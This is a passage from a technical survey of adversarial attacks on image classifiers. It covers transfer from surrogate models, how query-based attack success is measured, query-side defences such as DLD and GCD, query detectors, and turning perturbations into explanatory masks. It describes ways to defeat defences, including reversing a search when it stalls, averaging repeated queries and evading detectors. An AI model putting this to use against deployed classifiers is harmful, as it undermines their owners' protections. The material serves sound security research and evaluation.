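A perturbation that weakens the evidence for "cat" might make the surrogate classify the image as "fox" and the target model classify it as "dog". A non-targeted attack would succeed on both models, but an attack aimed at "fox" would fail on the target model because it requires both models to assign the image to the same wrong class.

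Wang and colleagues ran targeted and non-targeted versions of several attacks, using the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Non-targeted BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of images, but the targeted version produced the chosen class on 27.2%. On ViT, the rates were 54.3% and 4.4%. The targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of 10 and succeeded on every image against the surrogate, so its failures occurred in the transfer to other models. The gap depends on the method. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, reached 86.4% on Swin in its non-targeted version and 84.3% in its targeted version.

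Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier case in which only 18% of the targeted images made with an ensemble of ImageNet networks transferred to a commercial classifier.

### Which models resemble each other enough

With only two classes, a non-targeted attack has only one possible wrong answer to produce. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied this case with 60 networks that classify face images as authentic or manipulated. The networks covered every combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They tested each network as a surrogate against every other, giving 3,540 surrogate–target pairs. The perturbations, limited to an l∞ norm of 8/255, were made to get the surrogate to classify manipulated images as authentic.

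Both attacks almost always succeeded on the surrogate. On other detectors, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, had an average success rate of 7.2%, while CW-EOT had one of 19.5%. CW-EOT averages a margin loss over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. It also pushes the margin well below zero, so the transformations may not explain the whole difference. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate with the other measured properties held fixed.

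| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

The detectors are less robust than the low averages suggest. Mamede and colleagues excluded surrogates with the target's design or its complete set of manipulated training images. When they counted an image as fooled if any perturbation from the remaining surrogates worked, the average success rate was 64.5%. But an attacker would not know in advance which perturbation works. With two attacks per surrogate, there are 60 or 80 candidates per image, depending on the target, so an attacker might need that many queries to find one.

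Transfer depends on more than the similarity between surrogate and target, because some targets are easier to fool from any surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ATT attack, with ViT as the surrogate, fooled the convolutional VGG-16 on 79.7% of images but PiT, a transformer like ViT, on only 68.3%.

The surrogate's training also affects transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made non-targeted perturbations on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones, using both ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

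| Surrogate's training | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained targets had accuracies of roughly 59% to 69% on unaltered images, so not all of their errors came from the attack. They had also trained against changes of only 2/255, while the attack used 16/255, so more strongly defended networks might behave differently. Still, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that tests with only undefended surrogates underestimate transfer. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

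Other common practices make transfer look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including errors the target would have made without the attack. Even the weakest attacks had a "success rate" of about 40% against their adversarially trained target, and most of that is probably such errors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that non-targeted tests at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, can also overestimate transfer.

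That paper also covers vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. A non-targeted attack on such a model succeeds when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The tests use only samples that every surrogate and target handled correctly before the attack, to exclude ordinary errors. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between vision-language models to the shared numerical space in which they represent images and text. Some attacks on these models, such as VLAttack, alter the text as well as the image, so their success rates do not measure the effect of δ alone.

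### Why perturbations transfer

One explanation for transfer is that different networks learn the same features. Awad and colleagues support this with maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. For an adversarially trained network, the maps highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while for an ordinary one they highlighted feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the ostrich's shape should affect any network that relies on shape. The maps are consistent with this explanation but do not show that the perturbations transferred because they changed those regions. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses transferable attacks to produce maps of this kind.

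Another explanation is that the gradients of the two models point in similar directions. For linear margins and an l2 constraint, the required perturbation size is the target's minimum distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 0.2 therefore requires a perturbation five times the minimum. Momentum and averaging would help by removing the parts of the gradient specific to the surrogate.

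However, gradients at the original image describe only the effect of small changes, and transfer attacks often use large ones. Two networks could have quite different gradients at that image and still have similar decision boundaries. This would explain the success of MEF, an attack that looks for perturbations that still fool the surrogate after small further changes. If the target's boundary is a slightly displaced copy of the surrogate's, a perturbation well beyond the surrogate's boundary will probably cross both. A minimum-norm perturbation stops just past the surrogate's boundary, so it may not cross the target's.

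These explanations overlap, since shared features could produce both similar gradients and similar boundaries. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design may share local geometry, and that networks with the same training data may rely on the same cues. This would fit the different patterns for AutoAttack and CW-EOT, but the researchers did not measure gradients or internal features, so their results cannot distinguish between the explanations.

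### Correcting the surrogate with queries

An attacker who can query the target model can use the queries to correct the surrogate's errors. The simplest way is to submit the transferred image first. If the label has changed, the attack ends after one query. If not, a score-based attacker can start a random search from this image if its margin is lower than that of the usual starting image. A label-only attacker can extend δ in the same direction until the label changes, and then shrink δ.

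The attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient as a search direction and measure the slope of the target's margin along it with two queries. If the slope is negative, the gradient points the wrong way and the attacker reverses the direction. In the four-pixel example, the slope along the surrogate's l2 direction is zero, so the attacker learns from two queries that the direction is useless.

A good surrogate gradient can save many queries. With 150,528 coordinates, a surrogate gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.2 is as useful for one step as an NES estimate from about 12,500 queries. Adding 50 random directions orthogonal to the surrogate gradient would raise the cosine only to 0.201. However, random errors partly cancel over successive steps, while a surrogate's errors may repeat. The attacker therefore has to keep checking the margin and return to random directions when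 the surrogate gradient stops lowering it.

Label-only attacks can use surrogates in the same way, as PARS-OPT does to choose how to turn a ray. The benefit depends on what other information the search already uses. In Brunner and colleagues' targeted tests, a surrogate gradient added little to an attack that already used their other two biases.

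## Measuring an attack and the defences that act on queries

Researchers can measure how often an attack changes the label, how large its perturbations are and how many queries it uses. An attacker can usually improve one of these by making another worse, so a figure for one means little without the other two. The function S(ε, n) combines all three. It is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds a successful perturbation of norm at most ε within n queries. Papers on score-based attacks usually report S for one ε and one n. Papers on label-only attacks often report a median distance instead, which is the ε at which S reaches 50%. For example, HopSkipJump's median l2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries means that S(2.30, 5,000) was 50%.

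### Two attacks that swap places

Suppose two attacks have the same budget and the same ten images. Attack A succeeds on six images after 100 queries each and fails on the other four. Attack B succeeds on the same six after 300 queries each and on the other four after 1,500 each. In the last two columns below, a failed run counts as using the whole query limit.

| Query limit | Success, A | Success, B | Mean queries over successes, A | Mean queries over successes, B | Mean queries over all images, A | Mean queries over all images, B |
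|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 0% | 100 | none | 140 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 100 | 300 | 460 | 580 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 100% | 100 | 780 | 860 | 780 |

A is clearly better with a limit of 200, and B succeeds more often with a limit of 2,000. At the higher limit, A looks almost eight times as efficient if the average includes only successes, because only B's average then includes the four difficult images. B has the lower average when failed runs are also counted. The median over all images is lower for A (100 against 300) because the six easy images determine it. An attacker could do better than either method alone by running A for 100 queries and then switching to B, which would succeed on all ten images with an average of 700 queries.

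The same distortion appears in published results. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a defence that randomly rescales the scores, described below, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43%, but the average number of queries in successful runs also fell, from 115 to 92. Bandit's success rate fell from 100% to 1.6%, and its few remaining successes took an average of 4 queries, down from 213. If every failed run of Square Attack used its full 10,000 queries, the average over all images rose from 115 to about 5,700.

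### Which images and which budgets count

Images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack can make the attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, and an attack fools it on 40 of those using 500 queries each. The success rate is 50%, but counting the 20 original errors as successes raises it to 60%. If each of those 20 images takes one query, the average falls from 500 queries to 334. The average perturbation also shrinks by a third, because those images need none. Most evaluations avoid this by attacking only images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under attack, is 40% here. It deliberately includes the original errors, so readers have to compare it with the 80% accuracy before the attack.

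Random defences make an attack's success harder to measure, because the defence's own noise may cause a wrong answer. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may record a success that a second query would not reproduce. When Fu and colleagues added noise to the inputs of three ImageNet networks, accuracy on images the networks had previously classified correctly fell by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points without any attack.

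Results for different norms are comparable only if their budgets are, and the l∞ budget of 0.05 in many of these tests is much looser than the l2 budgets used alongside it. Budgets also vary between papers that use the same norm. For l2 attacks on ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 2, Scionis and colleagues used 3, and Dashtbani and colleagues used 5.

### The robustness–perturbation curve

A curve avoids reliance on one budget. Let d(x) be the norm of the smallest successful perturbation found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier already gets x wrong. The robustness–perturbation curve is

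ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε.

If five images have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, then ρ(0) is 80%, ρ(0.2) is 60% and ρ(0.5) is 20%. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from one run per image, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every ε. Since each d(x) is only an upper bound on the true distance, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Two classifiers' curves of accuracy against ε can cross, so ranking them at a single ε can be misleading. Suppose every image is at a distance of 0.4 for one classifier, while for another, half the images are at 0.2 and half at 1. The first classifier is right on 100% of images at ε = 0.3 and on none at ε = 0.5, while the second is right on 50% at both.

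Scionis and colleagues found such a crossing between two defended CIFAR-10 networks. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on l∞ perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained on l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the network trained on all three had a slightly larger area under its curve. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in the study, 17 moved at least five places in the l2 ranking as ε varied. Some of these moves may reflect small differences in accuracy, because one percentage point is only ten of the 1,000 test images.

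The ranking also depends on the norm. One network trained on l∞ perturbations ranked first of 20 under l∞ but 16th under l2, and another trained on l1 perturbations ranked first under l1 but 16th under l∞.

### Distance from the best known result

A high curve may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak. Scionis and colleagues therefore compared attacks with the best results from a pool of seven gradient-based methods. The pool includes an ordinary non-targeted run of each method, runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes, and five random restarts for the methods that support them. The smallest distances found for each image give the curve they call the attack frontier.

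They score an attack with an index from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench. Let E be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index is

(ρ(0) · E − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · E − area under the frontier),

with both areas measured from 0 to E. Suppose the classifier gets two images right, their best known distances are 1 and 2, and an attack finds 1.2 and 2. Then E is 2, the areas are 1.6 for the attack and 1.5 for the frontier, and the index is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

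Running the whole pool takes many queries, so Scionis and colleagues selected smaller ensembles. Their procedure repeatedly adds or extends whichever run improves the average index most per extra query, up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. On those 13, the largest ensembles had average indices of 98.9% for l1 and 99.6% for both l2 and l∞. They matched or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 networks under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l∞. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so its index was estimated by linear interpolation between ten budgets.

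The comparison was less favourable to the ensemble at a single budget. At the customary l∞ budgets, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks, and AutoAttack was better by 0.2 percentage points on average. The ensemble's largest advantage was under l2, on an ImageNet network whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. The ensemble therefore fooled at least 48 of the 203 images that AutoAttack had failed to fool within the same budget. On another ImageNet network, under l∞, AutoAttack fooled at least nine images that the ensemble missed. The frontier is therefore the best result of one pool of attacks, and other attacks may improve on it.

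Scionis and colleagues also rank defences without choosing an ε. They divide the area under a network's robustness–perturbation curve by the area under an ideal curve, built from the largest distance any network in the study achieved on each image. Each area equals the average of the distances d(x) for its curve, so the index is a ratio of average distances. The index weights every budget equally, including those large enough to change an image's true label, and a few images with very large distances can raise it. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise users also to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

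They suggest using fewer queries to compare a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so they reject the new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000. But the established defence's curve is also an upper estimate, and a better attack might lower it further. The shortcut is safe only if 12,000 queries have brought that curve close to its true value.

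Their query counts do not apply to black-box attacks because they count both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient and require the network's parameters. They warn that a pool of gradient attacks does not fairly test defences that hide gradients. A researcher can still use their method to measure black-box attacks by running several of them, recording the smallest distance after every hundred queries, and comparing each attack with the best result for each image.

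### Random scores

Query attacks work best when a classifier gives consistent scores and answers any number of queries. Several defences remove one of these conditions without retraining the classifier.

Random logit scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the raw scores by a positive number m, drawn at random for each query. For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.42 without scaling, 0.20 with m = 0.5 and 0.90 with m = 3. A random search may therefore keep a poor candidate that got a low m, and then reject better candidates that got higher ones.

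The scaling never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, but it makes the stated confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 4.5% with m between 0.5 and 1,000.

The table shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

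| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

With the wider range, about 99% of the draws are above 10. Most answers then have a probability near 1 for the top class and near 0 for the rest, so the defence probably works largely by flattening the scores.

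An attacker can try to counter randomness by repeating each query and averaging the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this with Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using ten queries per candidate and up to 1,000 candidates. The attack succeeded on 55.5% of images with the narrower range and 42.5% with the wider one, compared with 70% to 83% against three other random defences. They acknowledge that enough repetition could remove the effect of the randomness. An attack designed around the raw scores' relative spacing might do better than averaging, because the defence multiplies all the scores by a single factor and so preserves that spacing.

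### Misleading scores

A defence can also distort the scores in a fixed way, which averaging does not remove. AAA, a defence from 2022, divides the range of possible margins into intervals. In its linear version, the reported margin rises within each interval as the true margin falls, so an attack that lowers the reported margin raises the true one. In a second version, the reported margin follows a wave.

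Two groups defeated much of this protection in broadly the same way, by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stopped making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate against the wave version from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

Fu and colleagues designed their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to mislead searches in both directions. It also divides the margin into intervals, which were 6 units of raw score long in their tests. Within each interval, the reported margin jumps between two lines. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, the lines are 1.8 + 0.7L and 1.8 − 0.3L, and the defence switches between them every 0.12 units.

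Suppose a search finds an image with a true margin of 2.85, which falls on the lower line and is reported as 0.945. A better image with a true margin of 1.4 is reported as 1.38, so the search rejects it. Every other improvement within the interval also looks worse, so the search can progress only through a single step that changes the label. Seeking higher reported margins instead does not reliably help, because the attacker cannot tell which line a reported margin comes from.

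DLD preserves the predicted label and therefore the accuracy, but it can severely distort confidence. For example, if the true margin is 5.95, the top class is about 380 times as probable as the runner-up, but the scores DLD reports are almost tied.

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack on correctly classified ImageNet images, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under attack.

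| Search rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, wave | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept worse images | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, is much higher than AAA's, but it comes from simulated annealing, which is too weak even against the undefended network to show how much protection DLD gives. The other two networks have the same problem. DLD's lowest accuracies on them were 66.3% and 81.4%, also under simulated annealing, which only reduced accuracy to 61.5% and 78.0% without a defence. Fu and colleagues also took the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeded would give an accuracy at least as low, and probably lower.

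A theorem bounds the success of an ordinary search against a random version of DLD that uses the upper line with probability p. If each search step changes the margin by at most s, and the original margin is at least τ, the length of an interval, the search succeeds with probability at most p^⌊τ/s − 1⌋. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and s = 1, this is about 3%, even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, the ordinary attack fooled the defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of images. Evidently, many images have smaller margins, or the attack takes larger steps, than in the cases where the theorem gives a low bound.

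### Gradient confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) of Javeri and colleagues chooses the distortion separately for each image. The defender can compute how every raw score depends on every pixel, and GCD uses this to find altered probabilities whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. On ImageNet, it saves computation by directly adjusting only 20 of the 1,000 classes.

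GCD caused no loss of accuracy. With 1,000 queries and an l∞ budget of 0.05, it reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% under AAA and 47.3% under random scaling. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, GCD reduced the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%. GCD also distorted the scores more than either of the other defences. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA.

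Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the misleading one during Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 25 to 28 degrees for GCD and soon settled at 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. For very small random steps, the chance that a search wrongly accepts or rejects a step is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 28 degrees causes about one wrong decision in six. That would slow a search but would be unlikely to stop it, so the angle may not fully explain the low success rates. The calculation also does not apply to the large steps that Square Attack takes.

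The adaptive test of GCD used two modified versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers gave a success rate of 24.0%, and reversing direction gave 30.1%. Averaging counters randomness, which GCD does not use, and the reversing attack was designed against AAA. If these runs used the l∞ budget, both did worse than the unmodified attack, which had a success rate of 33.8%. An attack designed for GCD would be a stronger test.

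### What a failed search leaves in place

Random scaling, AAA, DLD and GCD are all meant to keep the predicted labels and so leave the decision boundary unchanged, which means that every perturbation that fools the undefended classifier still fools the defended one. Square Attack fooled Dashtbani and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 on every test image, but on only 43% with the widest random scaling. For the other 57%, the perturbations it had found on the undefended model are within the same budget and still work. A failed query attack therefore does not show that an image has no small adversarial perturbation, and an attacker who finds one on a surrogate can use it with a single query.

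The attacker can also ignore the scores. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both state that their defences do not protect against label-only attacks. Dashtbani et al. argue that such attacks need far more queries, but this argument is weaker now that the label-only DPAttack needs few queries at a large l∞ budget.

Defences that add noise to the input can change labels as well as scores, but in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests they reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 4 percentage points.

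### Detecting an attack from its queries

A defender who records past queries can look for the many near-identical images that an attack submits. Blacklight, an existing detector, stores short codes computed from parts of each image and flags a query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. However, legitimate users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera.

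Lee and colleagues add a test for correlated scores to the search for similar queries. Their detector first groups similar queries, using random rounding and random samples of pixels so that an attacker cannot easily predict which changes will make two images look different to it. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector examines how the score of the class predicted for the first query changes across the group. An attacker chooses queries using earlier answers, so this score tends to drift. The detector flags the group if the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, finds that successive scores are correlated. It does not alter answers, so it does not affect the classifier's accuracy, but it can raise false alarms.

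Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera stills. They used five attacks, some score-based and others label-only.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Harmless queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Harmless queries flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
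| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

A false-alarm rate of 6% is still substantial when attacks are rare. At that rate, 7,000 harmless queries produce 420 false alarms, compared with 50 correct alarms. The camera stills were also in random order, which would remove any natural drift in their scores. But in a separate test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of the harmless sequences.

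An adaptive attacker can try to make successive queries look unrelated. Lee and colleagues did this to Blacklight by exploiting the difference between the queries' actual similarity and Blacklight's quick approximation of it. They tested their own detector against OARS, an attack that probes a detector to learn how much random change is needed to avoid detection. They report that evading their detector required so much change that the attack no longer produced a successful adversarial example.

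The detector may also be too slow to stop some attacks. It identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack was not among the five attacks, but its median is 39 queries, so many of its runs could finish before detection. A perturbation from a surrogate model may need only one query, which leaves no sequence to examine.

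## Turning a perturbation into a mask

A perturbation has one number for every coordinate of the image, which is too much detail for someone who wants to know which area mattered. So researchers often convert it into a saliency map, which gives each pixel a number meant to show its importance. They then turn the map into a mask, which selects pixels or regions.

### From pixel changes to a region

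Elliott and colleagues use a direct procedure that needs only the original and attacked images:

1. Square the change to each coordinate.
2. Average the squares over the colour channels to get one number per pixel.
3. Blur the result, so that neighbouring pixels share their values.
4. Keep the pixels above a threshold.
5. Keep only the largest connected region.

For example, suppose a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels has these squared changes:

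```
0.16  0.01  0.01  0.01
0.01  0.09  0.09  0.01
0.01  0.09  0.09  0.01
0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
```

Without blur, a threshold at half the maximum, 0.08, keeps the central block and the top-left corner. They touch only diagonally, so if connected pixels have to share an edge, they are separate regions and the block is the largest. Raising the threshold to 0.6 of the maximum, or 0.096, leaves only the corner, so a small change in the threshold moves the mask to a different part of the image.

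Blurring makes the mask less dependent on single pixels, but it can join regions. If each value becomes the average of the 3 × 3 area around it (or the part of that area inside the image), the threshold at 0.6 of the new maximum keeps the block, the corner and the two pixels that connect them, seven pixels in total.

Elliott and colleagues tried three kinds of threshold: a fixed value, a fixed share of the pixels, and a multiple of the map's mean. In the example, the mean is 0.039, so without blur a threshold at twice the mean selects the block and one at 2.5 times the mean selects the corner. They searched for good thresholds by comparing the results with boxes drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. Someone trying to explain a single prediction usually has no such box to help choose a threshold.

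The procedure makes no queries, so it doesn't test whether the changes inside the mask would fool the classifier by themselves, and often they wouldn't. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) removed the smallest changes from Carlini–Wagner perturbations until they altered as few coordinates as the perturbations from their own, sparser attack. Only 6.7% of the trimmed perturbations still worked.

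### What the attack puts into the map

The norm largely determines the shape of δ, and therefore much of the map. Square Attack's l∞ version changes almost every coordinate by +ε or −ε. With ε = 0.05, the squared change is 0.0025 nearly everywhere, so a threshold keeps either almost the whole image or almost none of it. The exceptions are pixels so close to black or white that clipping reduced their change, and these look unimportant on the map only because of their original brightness.

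A sparse attack such as Sparse-RS needs no threshold, because the set of pixels it changes is already a mask. However, with a budget of 50 pixels, the mask may contain 50 pixels even if changing 10 of them would have been enough to cause a misclassification.

A label-only attack may leave traces of its starting image in the perturbation. If an attacker starts from another photograph s and only bisects the line between s and x, the perturbation is δ = t(s − x) for some t between 0 and 1, and its map is t² times the squared difference between the photographs. The classifier affects only t, so the map has the same shape for every classifier. Further steps add information about the classifier but may not remove all the traces. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* that the Boundary Attack shrinks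 the noise everywhere at once and usually keeps redundant noise to the end.

The map also depends on how the user measures change. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) limits the perturbation by perceptual quality and makes its maps from local SSIM values, so a pixel's weight depends on how much the structure around it has changed.

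### Restoring one patch at a time

A user who can query the classifier can remove changes that the attack did not need. The user divides the image into patches, restores the original pixels in one patch and submits the result. If the label is still wrong, the user leaves the patch restored. Otherwise, the user puts its perturbation back. The user then repeats the test for each remaining patch, keeping earlier restorations in place. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so one pass takes 196 queries.

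This clean-up needs only labels, and it never increases an lp norm because it only sets entries of δ to zero. It can make even the flat map from Square Attack informative, since some patches return to zero while others keep their full change.

Shi and colleagues use the same idea to shrink the perturbations of label-only attacks. Their method, PAR, starts with large patches and always tests the patch whose remaining change has the largest l2 norm. It records failures so that it doesn't repeat them. When no patches are left to test, it halves the patch width and continues wherever changes remain.

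Starting with large patches can save many queries. Suppose a 224 × 224 image is divided into 16 patches of 56 × 56 pixels, and the first round restores 12 of them. The other four contain 16 patches of 28 × 28 pixels. If the second round restores eight of these, the third round tests the 32 patches of 14 × 14 pixels that remain. At one query per patch, the total is 64 queries, compared with 256 for a single pass over 14 × 14 patches.

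Much of the starting noise was evidently unnecessary, since PAR reduced its median l2 norm from 40.5 to 4.3 on one vision transformer. HopSkipJump reached 16.4 by itself and 3.6 when it continued from PAR's result, without using more queries.

The cleaned-up mask is minimal in the sense that restoring any one of its patches would bring back the original label, but a smaller mask may exist. Suppose the original margin is 1, and the changes in patches A, B, C and D lower it by 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the user restores A first, the other three still lower the margin by 1.2, so the label stays wrong. Restoring any further patch would bring back the original label, so the mask is B, C and D. Testing the patches in the opposite order restores D and C and leaves A and B. Both masks are minimal in this sense, but the first is larger and omits A, the patch with the greatest effect.

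PAR could go wrong in the same way, because the patch with the largest change may also have the largest effect. A user who receives scores can first measure each patch's effect on the margin, using 196 queries, and then restore the patches with the weakest effects first. If the effects are additive, this order leaves the fewest patches perturbed.

In a neural network, the effect of one patch can depend on the others. A patch that the user couldn't restore early in a pass may become unnecessary later, so the user has to repeat the process until a full pass restores no more patches. Even then, restoring two patches together might be possible when restoring either one alone is not. A different perturbation might also need fewer patches, or patches in another part of the image.

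The clean-up works best on a perturbation that pushes the image well past the decision boundary. If the image is only just misclassified, restoring any patch that lowered the margin brings back the original label, so the mask stays large.

### Attacks that favour a few regions

Instead of cleaning up a finished perturbation, an attack can favour compact ones from the start. StrAttack, by Xu and colleagues, divides the image into blocks of pixels and minimises

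L(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ ‖δ_G‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

L is the Carlini–Wagner loss, δ_G is the part of δ inside block G, and the sum runs over all blocks. The weight γ controls the total size of the perturbation, and τ controls the preference for few blocks.

The last term favours perturbations concentrated in few blocks because it adds up the blocks' norms without squaring them. Suppose δ has an l2 norm of 0.3 in one block, 0.4 in another, and zero elsewhere. Its total l2 norm is 0.5, but it adds 0.7 to the penalty. A perturbation with the same total norm in a single block adds only 0.5. If the norms were squared, both perturbations would add 0.25.

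During the search, StrAttack repeatedly reduces the norm of δ in every block by the same amount, and sets δ to zero in blocks where the norm is already smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.1, a block's norm falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while a block with a norm of 0.08 becomes zero. Xu and colleagues used blocks of 13 × 13 pixels on ImageNet and 2 × 2 on smaller images.

The table compares StrAttack with the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack in targeted tests. It gives average-case results, and both attacks always succeeded.

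| Dataset | Attack | Changed coordinates | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 2,956 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

Xu and colleagues say that StrAttack achieves group sparsity at the same level of distortion as other attacks. That is roughly true of the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet StrAttack's l2 norm was 56% larger and its l∞ norm was 2.5 times as large. Its perturbations are sparse only compared with those of other attacks, since it still changed more than 52,000 coordinates per ImageNet picture.

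The block penalty shrinks useful blocks as well as useless ones, so Xu and colleagues add a second stage. They discard small changes, fix the remaining coordinates as the support, then remove the penalty and search again within that support. A black-box attacker could do the same with any search that can leave chosen pixels unchanged. This second search would also test whether a mask from the direct procedure contains a working perturbation.

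A mask from a targeted attack may show where the new class fits rather than where the image supported the original class. When StrAttack changed "ostrich" to "unicycle", the altered region followed the shape of a unicycle's frame. A non-targeted attack can have the same problem, because it also ends in a specific wrong class, and another run may end in a different one.

Other attacks limit the number of groups more directly. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) defines a group l0 norm as the smallest number of groups, such as rows, columns or patches, that together cover every changed coordinate. This number is hard to compute when groups overlap, so the attack uses a binary mask with one entry per group. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth approximation of a group l0 measure and reports a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It presents the resulting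 perturbation as a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change to the input that would have produced a different answer.

Elliott and colleagues make perturbations more compact without defining groups, by penalising changes to the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. A small change to the image can grow as it passes through a deep network, and the penalty discourages perturbations that rely on this growth. In their example, penalising changes in more layers made the perturbation more compact and concentrated it on the object. But this method needs access to the layers, and the published group-sparse searches use gradients.

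### Masks that blur or delete

The mask can also be the thing that the search optimises. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Deleting can mean blurring the pixel or replacing it with random noise or a constant colour. With a replacement value r(u), the change to the image is

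δ(u) = (1 − m(u)) · (r(u) − x(u)).

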